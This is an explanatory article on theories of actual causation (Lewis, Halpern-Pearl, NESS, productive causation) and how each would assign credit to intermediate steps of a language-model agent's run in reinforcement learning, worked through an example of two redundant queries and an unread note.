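# Actual Causation and the Reward of Intermediate Steps in Reinforcement Learning

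## Steps that cause success and steps that accompany it

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a system learns by trial and error. It receives a numerical reward after it acts, and training makes the behaviour that preceded the reward more or less likely. Success usually takes many steps. A chess program makes dozens of moves before it wins, and a language model working as a software agent may issue a hundred commands before its program runs correctly. Some of those steps caused the success, while others duplicated work, served as backups, or were irrelevant to the result.

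Philosophers and computer scientists study this difference under the name "actual causation". An actual cause is an event that caused a particular result on a particular occasion. In *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, Halpern (2015) contrasts "smoking causes lung cancer", a claim about kinds of events, with the claim that David's thirty years of heavy smoking caused the cancer he got last year. The second claim could be false even though smoking does cause cancer in general. Actual causation matters to reinforcement learning when a training scheme gives credit to the separate steps of a run, because the scheme then needs a rule for deciding which steps earned it.

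### Policies, runs and rewards

OpenAI's *Part 1*, the opening chapter of its Spinning Up course, defines the standard terms. The agent is the system that acts, and the environment is the world it acts on. A policy is the rule the agent uses to pick its next action, usually by assigning each possible action a probability. In a language model, the policy is the network, and an action can be one token (a word or a piece of one) or a whole message. A run, also called a trajectory, episode or rollout, is one sequence of states and actions from start to finish. The return is the total reward over a run, sometimes with each reward multiplied by a discount factor γ for every step of delay. Training aims to find the policy with the highest expected return.

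Almost every training method also uses the advantage of an action, which is how much choosing that action changes the expected return. Let V(s) be the expected return from situation s if the agent follows its policy, and Q(s, a) the expected return if it first takes action a and then follows its policy. The advantage of a is Q(s, a) − V(s). Suppose the return is 1 for success and 0 for failure, and the agent succeeds from s half the time, but 80 per cent of the time once it has run a search. The search then has an advantage of 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3. This figure averages over everything that might happen afterwards, so it is 0.3 whether the run goes on to succeed or fail.

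Rewards can arrive at different points. An outcome reward depends only on the final result of the run. *Beyond Trajectory-Level Attribution* (2026) treats this as the normal condition for many real tasks that language-model agents perform: the agent takes turn after turn, and a reward comes only at the end, if the goal was met. A step reward goes to an intermediate step and adds to what the system learns to maximise. In the version for language models that *Stop Summation* (2025) describes, a process reward model, which is a separate trained model, scores each step of a solution. The value of taking action a at step t is then the expected sum of that step's score and all later ones:

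Q(sₜ, aₜ) = E[ rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + … ]

Suppose a scheme gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0.1 for each search. With γ = 1, a correct run with five searches has a return of 1.5, while a correct run with one search has a return of 1.1.

### The credit assignment problem

Credit assignment means deciding how much each step of a run contributed to its result. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, named the problem in 1961. *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (Li, Lee and Bareinboim, 2026) quotes his description of the task as distributing "credit for success of a complex strategy among the many decisions" it involved. Minsky imagined a chess game that takes a million internal decisions to win, and asked whether each decision could get a millionth of the credit. He thought this would work only where the decisions were largely independent, and that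 machines built that way would be correspondingly weak at solving problems.

A program by Friedberg generated small computer programs of 64 random instructions and ran them. Whenever one succeeded, its instructions became more likely to appear again in the same places. The machine learned to solve some extremely simple problems, but it took about a thousand times longer than pure chance would have. Minsky attributed this failure to crediting instructions one at a time, when a program's success depends on groups of instructions, such as subroutines.

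Runs have become much longer since. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of 69 papers on credit assignment for language models and related techniques, reports some typical lengths. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 averages about 23,000 tokens on problems from AIME 2025, a mathematics competition. Agents that use tools take from ten to more than a hundred turns, and in one reported setup for SWE-bench, a benchmark of software repairs, they averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens. Several widely used methods give every token in such a run the same advantage. Zhang notes that if a run fails because of one wrong tool call at turn 3, each of the dozens of correct actions after it gets the same penalty as the wrong call.

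Luck, as well as length, makes credit assignment difficult. In *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues (2023) treat separating lucky outcomes from those caused by informed decisions as one of the main parts of the problem. They also say that the mathematical nature of credit is still poorly understood, although the problem was by then more than sixty years old.

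Li and colleagues built a small environment to isolate luck. The agent's first action sends it down one of two branches. On the upper branch, the last action determines the reward, with one choice always giving a reward of 1 and the other 0. On the lower branch, a fair coin decides between 1 and 0, whatever the last action is. If an agent takes the lower branch and receives 1, its run succeeds, but its last action had no effect on the reward. The record of that run looks just like a record of skill. The two runs differ in what would have happened after a different last action, and stating this precisely requires a model in which one thing can change while the rest stays in place.

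### Structural causal models

A structural causal model is a set of variables with equations that say how others determine each one, so that changes can be simulated. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) explains the idea with a gas grill. The knob, the gas level and the flame each run from 0 (off) to 3 (high), and the meat runs from 0 (raw) to 3 (well done). The other variables are 1 for yes and 0 for no. There are three equations:

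- Gas level = Gas connected × Gas knob
- Flame = Gas level × Igniter
- Meat cooked = Flame × Meat on

Gas connected, Gas knob, Igniter and Meat on are exogenous variables, whose values come from outside the model. The other three are endogenous, and the equations determine their values. A choice of values for the exogenous variables is called a context. With the gas connected, the knob at 3, the igniter pressed and the meat on, the equations give a gas level of 3, a flame of 3 and well-done meat. This solution is unique because the model is acyclic, meaning that no variable affects its own causes.

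An intervention replaces a variable's equation with a fixed value and leaves every other equation unchanged. If Flame is set to 1 in the grill example, the meat comes out rare, but the gas level stays at 3 because the flame does not determine the gas. This one-way behaviour distinguishes a structural equation from an ordinary algebraic one. In Halpern's example, X = U + Y, X gets its value from U and Y, but changing X would not necessarily change Y to X − U. Halpern and Pass (2025), in *Causality Without Causal Models*, write [X ← x]φ to mean that φ would hold if X were set to x. In the grill's context, [Flame ← 1](Meat cooked = 1) is true.

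A run of reinforcement learning fits the same form. Li and colleagues write an equation for each state, action and reward. Each state depends on the previous state, the previous action and some random noise, and each action depends on the state and the policy's own randomness. Changing a step means replacing the action the policy chose with another and working out the rest of the run.

The equations contain information that a log of the run does not. Zhang demonstrates this with a simple example. A hidden coin lands 0 or 1, the agent's action always matches the coin, and the reward is always 1. In one possible world, action 1 would always succeed, while action 0 would fail if the coin showed 1. In the other, action 0 would always succeed, while action 1 would fail if the coin showed 0. Choosing action 1 over action 0 therefore raises the reward, averaged over the coin, by ½ in the first world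 and lowers it by ½ in the second. Both worlds produce identical logs because failures would occur only when the action did not match the coin, which never happens. Text, actions and rewards alone are thus not enough to determine even whether the action deserves credit or blame. That requires knowing how the environment works, or being able to restore an earlier state and try something else.

### Two queries and a note

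Suppose an agent has to answer a factual question. It sends query B to a slow archive. Then it sends query A to a fast index and writes a note N to a file that nothing reads. The result of A arrives first, and the agent uses it to answer correctly. When the result of B arrives, the agent discards it. Both sources hold the right information, so either query would have been enough.

Let A, B and N equal 1 if the agent took the corresponding step. UA and UB record whether the agent used the result of each query, and Y records whether the answer was correct.

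- UA = A
- UB = B and not UA
- Y = UA or UB

In the run, A = B = N = 1, so UA = 1, UB = 0 and Y = 1. The variable N appears in none of the equations.

A is the cause of the correct answer. B is a preempted step, meaning that it would have produced the result if A had not done so first. N is a coincidental step, which is present in a successful run but has no effect on the result. These labels come from the story, before any formal definition, so one can test a definition against them. They do not depend on the order of sending, since B went out first but did not supply the answer.

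The model includes UA and UB because the shorter equation Y = A or B, though it gives the correct value of Y in every case, treats the two queries alike and so doesn't show which one caused Y. Halpern made this point in *Appropriate Causal Models and the Stability of Causation* (2014) about a well-known story in which Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock hits first and shatters it; Billy's, just as well aimed, would have shattered it a moment later. A model with variables only for the two throws and the shattering gives Suzy and Billy symmetric roles. Adding a variable for each rock that records whether it hits the intact bottle breaks the symmetry, and the resulting equations have the same form as those for the two queries, with Suzy in the place of A.

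B is a backup for A. If an intervention sets A to 0, UA becomes 0, UB becomes 1, and Y stays at 1, because the agent now waits for the archive and answers from that. In another kind of preemption, the backup never starts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a version in which Billy throws only if Suzy does not. An agent built like that would query the archive only after the index had failed, so a run in which the index succeeded would contain no archive query to reward. Here B did happen and is recorded alongside A, so a training scheme needs a rule for handling it.

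Two variants change the roles of the steps. In one, the agent reads both results, and either is enough for the answer. The equation for UB becomes UB = B, and both results contribute to the answer. A and B are then redundant steps, like two rocks that hit a window at the same moment. In the other, the agent sends a single query and chooses where to send it. Let S = 1 if it picks the index and S = 0 if it picks the archive, and assume the two tools are equally good. S is then a switch, which affects how the agent reaches the answer but not whether it does.

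| Version | Equations | Values in the run | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| First result used | UA = A; UB = B and not UA; Y = UA or UB | A = B = N = 1; UA = 1; UB = 0; Y = 1 | A cause, B preempted, N coincidental |
| Both results read | UA = A; UB = B; Y = UA or UB | A = B = 1; UA = UB = 1; Y = 1 | A and B redundant |
| One tool chosen | UA = S; UB = not S; Y = UA or UB | S = 1; UA = 1; UB = 0; Y = 1 | S switch |

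Redundant steps and switches are easy to confuse because changing any one of them leaves Y at 1. But removing both redundant queries makes the answer fail, while no value of S does. The agent had to query something, and S only determined what the agent queried.

The example is simpler than what real agents face. Its tools never fail, and Y leaves out the time and money spent on a needless archive query. The example also makes the strong assumption that nothing reads the note. A language model's earlier output normally stays in its context and can influence what it writes next, so a real note might affect the outcome even if no person or program ever opened the file.

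### Why the labels matter for training

The methods that Zhang describes give every token in a run the same advantage, so a good outcome raises the probability of every step in the run, whether or not the step helped. In the example of the two queries, one correct answer makes the index query, the archive query and the useless note all more likely next time.

One reply to this worry has some force for outcome rewards. *The Credit Assignment Problem*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, observes that a method can credit every action that came before a reward and still favour the good ones on average. The undeserved credit is noise, which should cancel out. Suppose the agent writes the note in half of its runs and answers correctly nine times in ten either way. Success then reinforces writing the note about as often as leaving it out, and over enough runs the two effects balance. For this to work,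 as the essay also says, the agent has to meet the same situation many times. An agent on a hundred-turn software task may never see the same situation twice.

If a step reward adds 0.1 for each note, a run with a note has a return 0.1 higher than the same run without one, and more runs will not remove this difference. Training will therefore make notes more common, even though they do not improve the answer.

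This kind of problem predates modern reinforcement learning. In John Holland's classifier systems, whose development the essay traces to the 1970s, many small procedures paid one another for services in an internal economy. A procedure that produced a good output received money and passed some of it back to the procedures that had activated it. Some procedures became parasites, accumulating money by activating useful procedures while contributing nothing themselves. The problem went unsolved for so long that some researchers stopped crediting individual rules and instead evolved whole sets of rules, keeping or discarding each set as a unit.

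## The but-for test and the Halpern-Pearl definition

One way to spot a parasite in a system like Holland's is to ask what would have happened without it. Under the but-for test, a step causes a result if the result would not have happened without the step. Courts use this test to decide who caused a harm. David Hume stated a version of it in 1748, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) credits him with the first explicit definition of causation in terms of counterfactuals, which are claims about what would have happened if something had been different.

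X = x is a but-for cause of a result φ if X = x and φ are both true in the run, and setting X to some other value x′ would make φ false, written [X ← x′]¬φ. Ablation, which removes a step to see whether the result changes, is a practical form of the same test.

The test works when a result depends on one step alone. If the agent had sent only query A, setting A to 0 would have left it with nothing to answer from, and A would have passed. But the agent also sent B, so Y stays at 1 when A, B or N alone is removed. All three steps fail, so the test does not distinguish the query that supplied the answer from a note that was never read. A scheme that rewarded only but-for causes would give this correct run no reward.

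### Lewis's chains of dependence

The philosopher David Lewis, whose 1973 theory made the counterfactual approach popular, knew that a cause can fail the but-for test, so he defined causation in two stages. An event e causally depends on an event c if both occurred and e would not have occurred without c. Then c is a cause of e if a chain of such dependences leads from c to e.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows how the chain helps. Two assassins take aim at a dictator. The first fires and kills him, and the second holds his fire because he sees her pull the trigger. The death does not depend on the first assassin's taking aim, because without her the second would have fired. But the presence of her bullet halfway to its target depends on her taking aim, and the death depends on the bullet being there, because by then the second assassin has given up his shot. The second link relies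 on Lewis's rule that one imagines the event away while keeping everything before it as it was. Otherwise one might reason that without a bullet in the air the first assassin must never have fired, and so the second would have.

An agent that drops its plan to query the archive as soon as it has queried the index would fit this pattern. The index's reply depends on the query, and the answer depends on the reply because, by the time the index replies, the agent is no longer going to consult another source.

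The chain approach fails in the case of Suzy and Billy's rocks. Suzy's rock being in mid-air depends on her throw, but the shattering does not depend on her rock being there, because Billy's is also on its way. No other event between her throw and the shattering completes the chain either. Philosophers call this late preemption, because only the shattering itself stops Billy's rock from breaking the bottle.

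Lewis's theory does not make A a cause of Y either, because the chain of dependence from A through UA to Y is incomplete. UA depends on A, since the agent cannot use a result it never asked for. But Y does not depend on UA, because setting UA to 0 gives UB = 1 and Y = 1.

Chains of dependence also count too many events as causes. In an example by the philosopher Ned Hall, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and walks on. The hiker ducked because of the boulder and would not have walked on without ducking, so by Lewis's definition the boulder caused the hiker to keep walking. Similarly, suppose a software agent breaks a file, repairs it and then passes its tests. The repair depends on the breakage and the pass depends on the repair, so the breakage is a cause of the pass. Lewis accepted such conclusions and thought they sound wrong only because people confuse what boulders generally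 do with what this boulder did.

Lewis was less satisfied with his treatment of late preemption. One possible repair is to describe the result in more detail. Without Suzy's throw the bottle would have shattered a moment later, so the shattering at that exact moment depends on her throw. Similarly, a correct answer within two seconds may depend on A even though an eventual correct answer does not. Lewis rejected this as a general policy because it counts too many things as causes. If a poison kills more slowly on a full stomach, eating dinner counts as a cause of the victim's death. If writing the note delayed the agent's answer by a second, the note would count as a cause of the answer.

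In 1986 Lewis cautiously favoured a different repair, quasi-dependence. If Billy were absent and Suzy threw exactly as before, the shattering would depend on her throw. Since the process from throw to shattering is the same in both cases, her throw is a cause in both. Quasi-dependence also gives the right verdict on A, by comparison with the run without B. It does less well when both processes run to completion. For example, when a major and a sergeant shout "Advance!" at the same time, the soldiers obey the major, who has the higher rank. But the sergeant's order reached them just as it would have if the major had been silent, so it would also count as a cause.

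Lewis's last theory, from 2000, replaced dependence with influence, which requires that whether, when and how the effect occurs vary with whether, when and how the cause does. A small change to Suzy's throw changes the shattering, while a small change to Billy's does not. But if Billy had thrown much earlier, he would have broken the bottle first, so the theory needs a limit on the size of the change. The theory also implies that December rain is a cause of a forest fire if it delays the fire from January to February.

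### The modified definition

Halpern and Pearl (2000), in *Causes and Explanations*, replaced the chain with dependence under a contingency, meaning a change in the surrounding circumstances. In their example, two fires are moving towards a house. The first burns it down, and the second would have done so soon afterwards. Whether the house burns down does not depend on the first fire in the actual circumstances, but it does under the contingency that firefighters arrive between the two. It is hard to say which contingencies to allow, because whether the house burns down also depends on the second fire under the contingency that nobody started the first.

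Halpern and Pearl published one answer in 2001 and a revised one in 2005. Halpern simplified the definition again in 2015, by allowing only contingencies that hold variables at the values they had in the actual run. In a model M and context u, X = x (where X may be one variable or several) is an actual cause of φ if it meets three conditions:

- AC1, factuality: X = x and φ are both true in (M, u).
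- AC2, dependence: there is a set W of endogenous variables, with actual values w, and an alternative setting x′ of X, such that [X ← x′, W ← w]¬φ.
- AC3, minimality: no smaller set of the variables in X satisfies AC1 and AC2.

When W is empty, AC2 is the but-for test, so every but-for cause is also an actual cause. The set W, its values and the alternative x′ together form a witness. AC3 excludes irrelevant events from a cause. Without it, if dropping a lit cigarette caused a fire, then dropping the cigarette and sneezing would also count as a cause.

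In the example of the two queries, A = 1 is an actual cause of Y = 1. AC1 holds because both are true in the run. For AC2, let W contain only UB, whose actual value is 0. Setting A to 0 makes UA equal 0. The archive's result would normally be used instead, but UB is held at 0, so Y = 0. AC3 holds because A is a single variable and Y stays at 1 if nothing changes.

B = 1 also satisfies AC1, but no choice of W satisfies AC2. Changing B to 0 leaves UA, and therefore Y, at 1, whichever other variables one holds at their actual values. B cannot be part of a larger cause either, because any set of earlier variables whose change makes Y = 0 must include A or UA. Each of these is a cause by itself, so AC3 rules out a set that also includes B. N is not a cause either, because it appears in no equation.

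The definition also covers the agent that broke its file and then repaired it. The breakage is not a cause of the tests passing, because they would have passed without it, whether or not the repair is held fixed. The repair is a cause, because without it the tests would have failed.

The witness for A is strange, because in it the agent queries the archive, has no other source and still does not use the archive's correct result. Rosenberg and Glymour, in *Actual Causality*, a review of Halpern's 2016 book of that title, make the same objection to the rocks example, where the witness is a world in which Billy, a perfect shot, throws at an intact bottle and misses. Halpern considers adding a rule that a witness must be at least as normal as what actually happened. If the witness in the rocks example breaks this rule, Suzy's throw is no longer a cause by itself, and the two throws together become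 the cause. The same change would make the preempted query B part of a cause. One defense of the witness is that an intervention is supposed to override an equation. Holding UB at 0 blocks one route to the answer to test the other, and need not describe anything the agent would do.

That defence is weaker when the candidate cause is an agent's decision, because changing an earlier event can change what the agent knows. *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2022) applies the definitions to runs in which several agents act on partial information.

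In one case in that paper, an agent held the hand (1, 2, 3) in the actual run and (2, 3, 4) in the witness, but its action counted as part of the cause under the Halpern-Pearl definition. Such differences arise constantly for a language-model agent, because changing an early step alters the text it reads at every later step.

### Redundant steps and the choice of variables

In the variant where the agent reads both results, UB = B. If A changes to 0, UB stays at 1 whether or not it is held fixed, so Y stays at 1 and A is not a cause. The same goes for B. Setting both to 0 gives Y = 0, and neither change is enough alone, so the pair A = 1 and B = 1 is a cause. Each query is therefore part of a cause, but N still is not. *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems* (2023) counts any part of a cause as a cause, a reading it attributes to Halpern.

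The verdict changes if one redundant step triggers the other. Rosenberg and Glymour describe a gang leader who orders his men to shoot a victim with him, knowing that they will obey. Any one shot would kill. Without the leader's action nobody shoots, so his action is a but-for cause, and AC3 then excludes his men. Rosenberg and Glymour call this result morally intolerable, but they accept the same reasoning for machines, where it identifies the component that needs replacing. That reasoning suits an agent whose index query automatically launches an archive query, because only the index query was a choice that training could change. It is less suitable when the agent chooses the two steps separately.

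The choice of variables, which separated Suzy's throw from Billy's, also affects the verdict on redundant steps. Halpern shows this with a forest fire that either lightning or a dropped match would have been enough to start, and the same argument applies to the redundant queries. Suppose the model records whether the answer rested on the index alone, the archive alone or both. In the run, the two "alone" variables are 0. If they are held at 0 and A is set to 0, no route to the answer remains, so A is now a full cause, as is B. Suppose instead that the model records only whether the answer rested on the index at all or on the archive alone. Its equations then match those of the preempted version, so B is not part of a cause, although the agent read both results.

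Halpern considers this a feature because the variables in a model show which details someone cares about. Halpern and Pearl likewise say that people should argue over which model represents the world better, as lawyers do. That is reasonable in a courtroom, but in automatic training nobody argues for a different model of each run. Which steps count as causes therefore depends on what the designers chose to record.

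### What changed between 2001 and 2015

The 2001 and 2005 definitions also use AC1 and AC3, but they let a contingency give variables values that they never had. To show that A is a cause, one can set B to 0, so that Y is 1 when A is 1 and 0 when A is 0. Setting A to 0 would make B a cause by the same reasoning, so both definitions also require sufficiency. Under the contingency, B = 1 must still produce the result even if other variables on its route return to their actual values. UB was actually 0, and Y is 0 when A is 0, B is 1 and UB is 0, so B is not a cause. N is not a cause either, because Y does not depend on it under any contingency. All three definitions therefore agree about the original example.

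The three versions of the definition disagree about redundant steps. In the variant where the agent reads both results, Y depends on A if B is set to 0, and A = 1 is still sufficient for the outcome when B returns to its actual value of 1. A and B are therefore each a cause under the two earlier versions. The 2015 version does not allow B to be held at 0 while testing A, so only the pair is a cause. Halpern proved that every part of a cause under the 2015 version is a cause under both earlier ones. The converse is false, and the extra causes prompted the revisions.

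Hopkins and Pearl found the example that led to the 2005 version. A prisoner dies if one man loads a gun and a second fires it, or if a third man loads and fires his own. The first man loads, the second does not fire, and the third kills the prisoner. Under the 2001 definition, loading the unfired gun is a cause of the death, because the death would depend on it if the second man fired and the third did not. Likewise, an agent that writes a script, never runs it and solves the task another way would get credit for the script. The 2005 version requires the cause to be sufficient for the outcome even when only some of the imagined changes are made. If only the third man's action is changed, so that neither he nor the second man fires, the prisoner lives, so loading the gun is not a cause.

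The 2001 and 2005 definitions still count other bystanders as causes. Suppose a bodyguard puts an antidote in a cup of coffee that nobody has poisoned. The antidote is then a cause of the drinker's survival, since it would have mattered if someone had added poison. Under the same definitions, when a candidate wins by 17 votes to 2, the two opposing voters are not causes of the victory, but they become causes if the ballot includes a third candidate who receives no votes. The 2015 definition does not count these voters as causes, because showing that their votes mattered requires imagining other people voting differently.

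The definition only partly excludes the antidote. The drinker would die if the bodyguard left out the antidote and the assassin added poison, but neither change alone would be enough. The antidote and the absence of poison therefore form a joint cause of survival, much as the two redundant queries form a joint cause. Halpern finds this "not so unreasonable", but a training scheme that rewarded parts of causes would reward an agent for guarding against an error that was never there.

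Causes are also easier to compute under the 2015 definition, although the problem is still hard in general. Deciding whether a single variable's value is a cause is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every large model. Under the 2001 definition, the same problem belongs to a class that computer scientists believe is harder still. Part of the difficulty is choosing W, because 100 variables that could be held fixed give 2¹⁰⁰ possible sets. Alechina, Halpern and Logan proved in *Causality, Responsibility and Blame in Team Plans* that the problem becomes tractable for plans whose equations contain no "not". The redundant queries meet that condition, but the preempted query does not, because its equation is UB = B and not UA.

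### Degrees of responsibility

At least under the earlier definitions, a yes-or-no test of causation does not distinguish a decisive step from one of many duplicates. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, added a degree of responsibility to the 2001 definition. A step that is not a cause has degree 0. A cause has degree 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other variables whose values must change before the result depends on the cause. In an election won 6–5, each vote for the winner has degree 1 because it is already decisive. If the result is 11–0, each vote has degree 1/6, since five other voters would have to switch sides before any one vote became decisive.

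For the two redundant queries, k = 1, because the answer depends on A once B changes to 0. A therefore has degree 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2, and B has the same degree by symmetry. With three redundant queries, the other two would have to change to 0, so each query would have degree 1/3. With n redundant queries, each has degree 1/n.

These degrees add up to 1 for redundant steps, but their total varies from case to case. The degrees of the eleven voters in the unanimous election sum to 11/6, and those of the six winning voters in the close one sum to 6. According to *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (2016), the measure qualitatively captures how people allocate responsibility.

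Under the formula, the preempting query A has degree 1, because the witness holds UB at 0 and changes no other variable. However, Chockler and Halpern point out that one might refuse to consider a world in which Billy throws accurately and misses. The witness must then remove Billy's throw, and this one change lowers Suzy's degree to 1/2. Alechina and colleagues use a later formula, designed for the 2015 definition, that counts variables held fixed as well as variables changed. The degree is 1/k, where k is now the smallest possible total number of variables in the cause and W. For A in the original run, the cause contains A and W contains UB, so k = 2. For a redundant query, the cause contains A and B and W is empty, so k is again 2.

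| Step | Chockler and Halpern | The same, with the odd witness barred | Alechina and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, whose result the agent used | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| B, preempted | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| N, coincidental | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A or B when both results are read | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

None of the three rules rewards the preempted query or the note. Only the first gives a query more reward for producing the result alone than for producing it jointly with other steps.

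The degree of responsibility can be calculated only when the whole run is known. For someone who is still deciding what to do, Chockler and Halpern define a degree of blame, which is the expected degree of responsibility over the situations that person thinks possible. Suppose ten marksmen fire at a prisoner and only one has live bullets, but nobody knows which. That marksman has responsibility 1 and the others 0, but each has a degree of blame of 1/10. The same calculation applies to good results. If the index replies first in nine runs out of ten and the archive in the other, sending A has an expected responsibility of 0.9 and sending B 0.1.

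The index always replies in the end, so B never makes a correct answer more likely, yet it still gets its 0.1. *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems* gives a definition of responsibility, inspired by Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, that would exclude B because it requires an action to make the outcome more probable than some alternative action would. But A also fails this condition, because leaving it out does not lower the probability of a correct answer as long as the agent sends B.

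## Where definitions of a cause disagree

The philosopher Ned Hall argued in 2004 that the word "cause" covers two relations. An effect depends on an event if the effect would have been different without the event. An event produces an effect if its influence reaches the effect through a chain of intermediate events. *Productive Actual Causation* (Lee and Bareinboim, 2026) uses this distinction to explain why definitions that agree about easy cases disagree about preemption and switches. Query A produced the correct answer through UA, but the answer did not depend on A, because it would have been correct without it. With a switch, the answer does not depend on the choice of tool either, and it is harder to say that the choice produced the answer, since the other choice would also have led to it.

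### The switch under the Halpern-Pearl definition

In the version with one tool, S = 1 sends the query to the index and S = 0 sends it to the archive, so UA = S, UB = not S, and Y = UA or UB. Under the 2015 Halpern-Pearl definition, let W contain only UB, which is held at its actual value of 0. Setting S to 0 then makes UA = 0, so Y = 0, and S = 1 is therefore an actual cause of the correct answer. If the agent had picked the archive, S = 0 would have been the cause by the same reasoning, with UA held at 0.

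The calculation for A in the original run was the same, with UB held at 0, so the definition cannot count A as a cause and exclude S. Lee and Bareinboim regard the verdict on S as a mistake, because a switch only reroutes a result that was going to happen anyway. But *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality* (2017) argues that a railway switch can be a cause whichever way it points and whichever track the train takes. Ordinary speech may not settle the matter. There is more reason to side with Lee and Bareinboim in training, because if the two tools are equally good, the agent has nothing to learn from S, and credit for S would only reinforce whichever tool it happened to pick.

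### Wright's test and its successors

The legal scholar Richard Wright proposed a definition closer to production in 1985. Under his NESS test (short for "necessary element of a sufficient set"), an event is a cause if it belongs to a set of actual conditions that was enough for the effect and would not have been enough without it. Wright opposed counterfactual theories and was sceptical of accounts built on structural equations. *The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation* (Beckers, 2020) nevertheless expresses the test in structural equations, by reading each equation as a combination of causal laws. For example, Y = UA or UB combines the law that if UA = 1 then Y = 1 with the law that if UB = 1 then Y = 1. An event is a direct NESS cause if it is a necessary part of a set that is sufficient for the effect under a single equation. It is a NESS cause if a chain of direct NESS causes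 leads from it to the effect.

In the two-query run, A = 1 is enough for UA = 1, which is enough for Y = 1, so A is a NESS cause. B is not, because it can affect the answer only through UB, and UB = 0 does not help make Y = 1. If two queries are redundant, both are NESS causes. But the switch is also a NESS cause, through the chain from S to UA to Y. As with Lewis's chains, if an agent breaks a file and the file is then repaired, the break is a NESS cause of the tests passing.

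Beckers and Vennekens (2018), in *A principled approach to defining actual causation*, treat production as necessary but not sufficient for causation, and dependence as sufficient but not necessary. They add to production a condition called asymmetry, which *The Transitivity and Asymmetry of Actual Causation* (2015) states in symbols: if an event caused an effect, the event's absence would not have caused the same effect. Beckers shows that, ignoring timing, the resulting definition is equivalent to the NESS test plus the requirement that some other value of the variable would have failed the test.

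Asymmetry rules out the switch as a cause, because S = 0 would have produced the answer through the archive. Unfortunately, it also rules out A. If the agent had not sent A, UA would have been 0, which together with B = 1 is enough for UB = 1 and so for Y = 1. The absence of A would therefore also have produced the answer. The full 2018 definition also assigns a time to every event, and Beckers says it needs such extra information to handle preemption. Lee and Bareinboim list this failure under the 2018 definition, but they test a version without the times.

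Beckers then proposed the counterfactual NESS definition (CNESS), under which an event is a cause if it NESS-causes the effect along some path and its alternative would not have done so along any part of that path. A is a cause again, because it worked through UA, whereas its absence would have worked through UB. But the switch is also a cause again, because S = 1 works through UA and S = 0 works through UB.

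### Productive actual causation

The definition that Lee and Bareinboim propose is meant to accept A and refuse S. As before, one changes X from x to x′ and may fix a set W of other variables. The values in W need not be the actual ones, but W may contain only variables that the change to x′ would leave as they were. X = x causes Y = y if three conditions hold for some x′ and W:

- C1, dependence: with X at x′ and W fixed, Y is no longer y, and intervening on only some of these variables could not have changed Y.
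- C2, production: a path outside W leads from X to Y, and every intermediate variable on it changes its value and is itself a cause of Y = y.
- C3, asymmetry: if X had been x′, then X = x′ would not have met C1 and C2 for the same result.

For the switch, changing S to 0 changes both UA and UB, so neither may go into W. With nothing held fixed, UA becomes 0, UB becomes 1, and Y stays at 1, so C1 fails and S is not a cause. S is a cause under the Halpern-Pearl definition only because that definition allows UB in W.

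To test A, the modeller can also change B, which does not depend on A. Setting both to 0 gives Y = 0, but setting only one of them to 0 does not. UA lies on the path from A to Y, changes from 1 to 0, and is itself a cause when B is again set to 0. C3 holds because the absence of A fails C1. If the agent had not sent A, setting A to 1 would guarantee Y = 1 whatever the value of B. A is therefore a cause. B fails C2 because its only path to Y runs through UB, which was 0 in the run and is still 0 in the test.

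| Definition | Switch S | Preempting query A | Preempted query B | Each redundant query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halpern-Pearl (2015) | Cause | Cause | Not a cause | Part of a joint cause |
| NESS | Cause | Cause | Not a cause | Cause |
| NESS with asymmetry, no timing | Not a cause | Not a cause | Not a cause | Cause |
| CNESS | Cause | Cause | Not a cause | Cause |
| Productive | Not a cause | Cause | Not a cause | Cause |

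Andreas and Günther (2020) also offer a definition meant to solve all three problems. It analyses production using a kind of conditional instead of structural equations.

The last row of the table is less secure than it looks, because it covers only late preemption. Suppose the agent queries the archive only if it has not queried the index, so that B = not A. Removing A now changes every other variable that matters, so W must be empty, and the archive supplies the answer instead. Under the productive definition, the index query is therefore not a cause of the correct answer, even though the agent sent it and used its result. Under the Halpern-Pearl definition, it is a cause, because B can be held at 0. Lee and Bareinboim reply that the equation describes a switch, and they offer a repair from law, where a voluntary act can break a causal chain. If the modeller declares B a voluntary choice,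 W may hold B at 0, and A becomes a cause. Agents that try a second source only when the first gives no result are common, so the verdict on an ordinary step would depend on whether someone had labelled the backup a choice.

### What a training log must record

If the log of the two-query run lists the queries and the final answer but omits which query's result the agent used, it supports only the equation Y = A or B, which is also the equation for redundant queries. B then becomes a cause under the productive definition and part of a cause under the 2015 definition. No definition can distinguish preemption from redundancy here, because both have the same model.

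The log might also omit B, perhaps because the archive query runs automatically every time. The equation then becomes Y = A or not A, which is always 1. Lee and Bareinboim point out that this matches a switch with its intermediate variables removed, so any definition that doesn't count switches as causes can't count A as a cause here.

| What the log records | Equation | Causes under the productive definition |
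|---|---|---|
| Both queries and whose result was used | UA = A; UB = B and not UA; Y = UA or UB | A |
| Both queries | Y = A or B | A and B |
| Query A, with the archive query taken for granted | Y = A or not A | None |

Another option is to put the missing detail into the outcome. In an example by Lee and Bareinboim, Alice and then Bob each send a file to a server. If the server keeps the first file, only Alice is a cause of what it holds; if it keeps the last, only Bob is; if it merges the files, both are. The Halpern-Pearl, Beckers-Vennekens, CNESS and productive definitions all give these answers. If the log records only that some file appeared, both people are causes under all four definitions, however the server handles the files, so the choice of record matters more here than the choice of definition.

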